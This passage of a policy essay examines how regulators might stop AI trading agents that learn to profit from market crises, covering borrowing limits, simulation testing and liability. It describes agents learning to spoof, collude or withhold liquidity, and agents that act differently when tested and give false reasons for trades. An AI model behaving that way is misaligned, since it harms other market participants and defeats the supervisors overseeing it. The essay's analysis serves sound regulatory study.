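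Position limits also have gaps. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission's own limits apply to futures on 25 physical commodities, such as wheat, crude oil and natural gas. They do not cap holdings of company shares or Treasuries, where the two crises described earlier took place. Position limits also cannot stop a market maker from withholding its offers, because it can do so without holding a position.

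Limits on borrowing protect potential victims by making it harder to force them to sell. The fund in the first section puts up £20 million of its own money to buy £100 million of shares, and its stake must stay at or above 15% of the holding's value. A 5.9% fall in the share price triggers a margin call. If the fund had to put up £30 million, the price would have to fall 17.6%. An agent would then have to push the price down three times as far to force the same sale, and would have to sell about three times as much to do so if each share sold moves the price by the same amount.

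Borrowing limits also work against accidental amplification. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* of 26 November 2026 describes hedge funds' borrowing as still high by historical standards. Market contacts had told the Bank that funds cutting their borrowing contributed to a recent rise in French government bond yields, though little of the stress spread to other markets. That is selling under constraint, as in March 2020, and borrowing limits would reduce it whether or not any agent wanted it. However, regulators have to set these limits in calm times, because tightening them during a crisis forces the sales they are meant to prevent.

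Emergency lending could also break the chain, because fast loans would spare a solvent fund from selling. *Artificial Intelligence and Financial Stability*, an essay that Naked Capitalism carried in 2025, recommends automatically triggered liquidity facilities and official AI systems that can communicate directly with those of private firms. But an agent can aim for the price at which a predictable rescue begins, as the Treasury example showed. The danger is smaller if the authority lends against bonds at a penalty rate than if it buys them above the market price, because a loan does not give bondholders a profit.

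### Testing before deployment

EU and UK rules require firms to test trading algorithms away from the live market and to check that they will not contribute to disorderly trading. Firms must also run a yearly stress test with twice the highest volume of messages and trades from the past six months. The stress test can show that a program slows down or crashes, but not whether it earns more when other traders are in trouble.

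A test of whether an agent has learned to profit from instability would need prices that respond to the agent's orders, borrowers who may have to sell when prices fall, and other agents that learn. Mizuta's search, for example, found manipulation only when its trades moved prices. The test needs other learning agents because an agent that behaves well alone might coordinate with a rival. Firms will not show one another their models, so a supervisor would probably have to host the test and keep each model confidential.

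In Project Logos, the Bank of England and the innovation arm of the Bank for International Settlements are already studying AI agents that manage portfolios in simulated markets, according to Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026). The project focuses mainly on herding, according to Breeden and an earlier letter reported in Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Says It Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System* (2026). Breeden added that the work could explore whether to build public policy goals into agents' objectives. To detect an incentive to destabilize markets as well as herding, the researchers would also have to track who profits and rerun the simulation with the agent's effect on prices removed, as in the tests described in the section on many agents.

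If an agent takes none of 1,000 simulated opportunities to start a crisis, its true rate of taking them could still be as high as 0.3%, at the 95% confidence level. At that rate, an agent that met 100 such opportunities a day would take one about every three days. Firms also retrain their agents, so a certificate based on such a test can go out of date within weeks.

The agent may also recognize that it is being tested. Breeden pointed to evidence that some models behave differently in testing than in use. 信報財經新聞's *AI丨英央行官員:智能體興起或引發市場崩盤* (2026) reports that she compared them to teenagers, who lie about what they have done and act differently when watched. This problem applies mainly to agents built on language models, not to simple Q-learners.

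Brunnermeier, who co-developed the predatory trading model, argues in *Artificial Intelligence and the Brave New World in Finance* (2026) that AI agents may learn how people think while people remain unable to understand the agents. Outsiders could not then verify an agent's objectives, and a harmful objective would go undetected. He proposes keeping separate market segments as a human fallback, simplifying central-bank rules, and having central banks be less deliberately vague about how they will act.

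Brunnermeier's argument is a stronger objection to reading an agent's reasons than to tests that change the agent's reward or price impact and measure what happens, because those tests don't need shared concepts. The reduced vagueness he calls for would also make a rescue more predictable and therefore easier to exploit.

### Manipulation without a guilty mind

If every safeguard fails and an agent deepens a crash while making its owner a large profit, whether anyone has broken the law depends partly on the country. In the United States, much depends on what the trader intended. Civil cases in the EU and the UK depend more on the trades' actual or likely effects.

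| | United States | EU and UK |
|---|---|---|
| Spoofing | Placing an order with the intent to cancel it | Placing an order likely to give a false or misleading signal |
| Moving a price | Intending to create an artificial price, or using deception knowingly or recklessly | Trading in a way likely to secure an abnormal or artificial price, without a legitimate reason |
| Criminal cases | Require a guilty state of mind | Generally require a guilty state of mind |

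The American rules work reasonably well when a person designs the scheme. In 2015 a jury convicted the futures trader Michael Coscia of spoofing after his programmer testified that Coscia had wanted a program that placed orders to act like a decoy. That testimony connected the program's behaviour to a human plan. Byrd's agent learned to spoof by being rewarded for profit, so no programmer could have given similar testimony about it.

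Intent matters even more when the trades are genuine. In 2018 a Credit Suisse investment product that paid investors when the US stock market was calm lost more than 90% of its value in a single evening. Investors alleged that the bank had known its own hedging trades would destabilize the market for volatility futures, had sold more of the product to make the effect larger, and had profited from the collapse. In 2021 a US appeals court let the claim proceed, without deciding whether the allegations were true. It held that ordinary trades on the open market can be manipulative if the trader intends them to be. If a trained agent had made the same trades for the same profit, the investors would have had to identify a person who intended the manipulation.

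Recklessness covers part of the gap. A firm that saw its agent push borrowers into distress and left it running would have a weak defense. But a standard based on what the firm knew gives it a reason not to test the agent, because testing might produce the evidence a prosecutor needs, and without testing the firm can say it didn't know.

The European wording fits learning agents better. It covers orders sent by algorithms and mentions orders that start or worsen a trend, if they create a misleading signal. Authorities do not have to prove intent, but it can still matter in the defence. A firm may escape the ban on moving prices if it had legitimate reasons and followed accepted market practice, and an agent's expectation that the price would fall sounds like a legitimate reason to sell.

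An agent built on a language model may also give a false reason for its trades. In an experiment by Luo and colleagues, Claude Fable accepted more forbidden orders when it could read the trader's explanation. A court that relied on the agent's own account could be misled in the same way.

### Judging effects, or making the firm pay

The simplest way to close the gap is to drop intent from every rule and judge trades by their effects, but selling lowers prices, so every large seller in a crash has a harmful effect. The mutual fund company in the flash crash deepened the fall while trying to protect its investors, and a fund that must repay departing customers has no choice but to sell.

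Suppose 1,000 funds sell heavily during a crash, and five of them are predators. A test that catches four of the five and wrongly flags 5% of the rest will flag about 50 honest sellers. Investigators could clear them afterwards, but the fear of being investigated would still affect how funds trade. Funds might sell at the first sign of trouble, before their sales could look suspicious, or avoid buying fragile assets that they might later have to sell. Either response would leave the market with fewer buyers.

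A better test, modeled on the one in the second section, would be whether the trade would still have been worthwhile if it had no effect on the crisis. A fund that traded because it needed cash would pass. Regulators usually can't apply this test to a person, because nobody can repeat a person's past decision, but they can rerun an agent from a saved copy with its price impact switched off. They would need to require firms to keep each version of the model, its reward function and the data it received. Lawyers would still argue over the simulator, since a small change in assumed price impact could change the verdict.

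The other alternative is to hold the deploying firm liable for what its agent does, regardless of fault. The firm chose the reward, earns the profit and can switch the agent off. In the worked example, the agent's sale gains 0.5 and adds 3 percentage points to the chance of a crisis that costs others 1,000. If the firm had to pay for every crisis its agent caused, its expected bill would be 30. Even if courts traced only one such crisis in ten to the agent, the expected bill would be 3, six times the gain.

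But a small firm cannot pay the damages from a financial crisis. If its capital is 100, its expected payment drops to 0.3 at the same detection rate, and the sale is profitable again. Liability would therefore have to come with minimum capital or compulsory insurance. Courts would also face the problem of shared causes from the previous section, since each of two firms could argue that a forced sale would have happened without its agent. Dividing the damages among everyone who sold would again punish ordinary selling.

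Liability also affects the third condition, that the expected gain exceeds the cost, only indirectly. The firm pays, and the agent will keep selling until the firm changes the agent's reward or restricts its trades. A firm might respond by withdrawing from market making, since market makers are the most likely to be present at a crash.

A middle course is to excuse a firm that took reasonable precautions. This rewards testing instead of penalizing it, but regulators would have to define which tests are enough, and firms might do only the minimum. UK regulators can already sanction senior managers who fail to take reasonable steps to prevent breaches in their part of a business. Hall warned in 2024 that heads of trading would be held responsible if their AI traders went wrong, and Breeden insisted that a human must answer for the model, according to the 信報財經新聞 report.

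### What authorities said in 2026

In her June speech, Breeden called AI's growing cyber capabilities her most immediate concern for financial stability. Her remarks on trading were mostly about herding. She warned that agents could amplify volatility in stressed markets if they respond alike to the same triggers, especially if their objectives drift from their original goals or from public policy. She did not discuss the kind of agent Hall imagined in 2024, which learns that stress is profitable. Such an agent could amplify volatility without any drift in its objective, because its goal would be trading profit throughout.

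Beyond herding, the Bank's November report says that recent incidents have shown how difficult it is to align and control both individual agents and groups of them, and links this mainly to cyber and operational risk. On markets, Business Quarter reports that the Financial Policy Committee examined what happens when many agents respond to similar information. The Committee noted that harm could arise even when each system works as intended. This observation applies equally to herding and to an agent that has learned to profit from disorder.

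Hall returned to the subject the same month, warning that autonomous agents could collude, amplify volatility and threaten the provision of liquidity (Jakubowski, 2026, *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*). Collusion implies that the agents gain, but the other two effects could result either from profit seeking or from many agents protecting themselves at once.

In a speech in Milan on 16 November, Michael Barr, a governor of the US Federal Reserve, named herding as one risk and self-learning algorithms that could manipulate and destabilize markets as another, according to Reuters' *Fed’s Barr warns on AI risks to financial system* (2026). In February 2025 he had said that agents told to maximize profit might converge on coordinated manipulation that fuels bubbles and crashes, as Treasury & Risk's *AI's Speed Presents Risks to Financial Markets* (2025) reported.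 Dou, Goldstein and Ji have produced something close to this in simulation.

Federal Reserve Governor Barr proposed safeguards for AI agents that move customers' deposits and might speed up a bank run. 金融界's *美联储理事Barr称AI智能体或加大未来银行挤兑风险* (2026) lists explicit consent for particular actions, technical limits on what agents can do, and constraints based on both rules and values. Technical limits would also apply to trading, but a customer's consent would not protect the rest of the market from a profitable sale.

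### The case for leaving the rules alone

Many regulators think existing law, which applies whatever technology a firm uses, is a good starting point. The UK's Financial Conduct Authority said in 2025 that it did not plan extra regulations for AI and would rely on its existing frameworks. Firms must already control their algorithms, and market manipulation is illegal. New rules written for today's agents could be obsolete within a year, and might keep smaller competitors out of a market that already depends on a few large firms.

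The threat remains mostly hypothetical. Barr said in Milan that firms were not yet widely using generative AI for autonomous trading (EconoTimes, *Fed Warns AI Agents Could Speed Bank Runs*, 2026). Lisa Cook, another Federal Reserve governor, has warned of collusion and manipulation by AI traders, but she thought the research showed only a small likelihood of either (National Mortgage News, *Fed's Cook sees risk in gen AI-manipulated financial trading*). Hall told Parliament in 2025 that if the Bank of England noticed a problem, it would usually raise it with the firms first and then with regulators (Commons, *BOE Currently Sees No Systemic AI Risk*).

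Breeden is less sure that the present framework will last. In April she rejected a parliamentary committee's charge that the Bank was taking a "wait and see" approach (Breeden, 2026, *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services*). By June she was saying that financial regulation's "frameworks were not built to contemplate autonomous agents" and that keeping a human involved in every action was unlikely to be realistic. Barr worried in late 2025 that the United States would lower its guardrails too far, according to Bloomberg Law's *Fed’s Barr Calls for Guardrails as Financial Sector Adopts AI* (2025).

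Adoption could also change faster than law. Business Quarter reports that 46% of the firms that answered the Bank's October survey in full had agents that could act within set restrictions, and 22% had agents with conditional autonomy. These figures cover every kind of task, so they don't show how many firms use agents for trading. But a firm that has already built the controls for one kind of agent needs less time to deploy another.

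Existing rules work well against agents that deceive other traders. European law can apply to an agent that spoofs, whatever its owner intended, and American regulators can detect the pattern even if they find it harder to prove the offence. The rules are much weaker against an agent that uses genuine orders or places no orders. EU and UK rules require firms that make markets by algorithm to commit to quoting for at least half of the trading day, but suspend this obligation in exceptional circumstances, including extreme volatility. A market maker that has learned to withhold its offers when rivals cannot replace them may therefore break no rule when withholding is most profitable.
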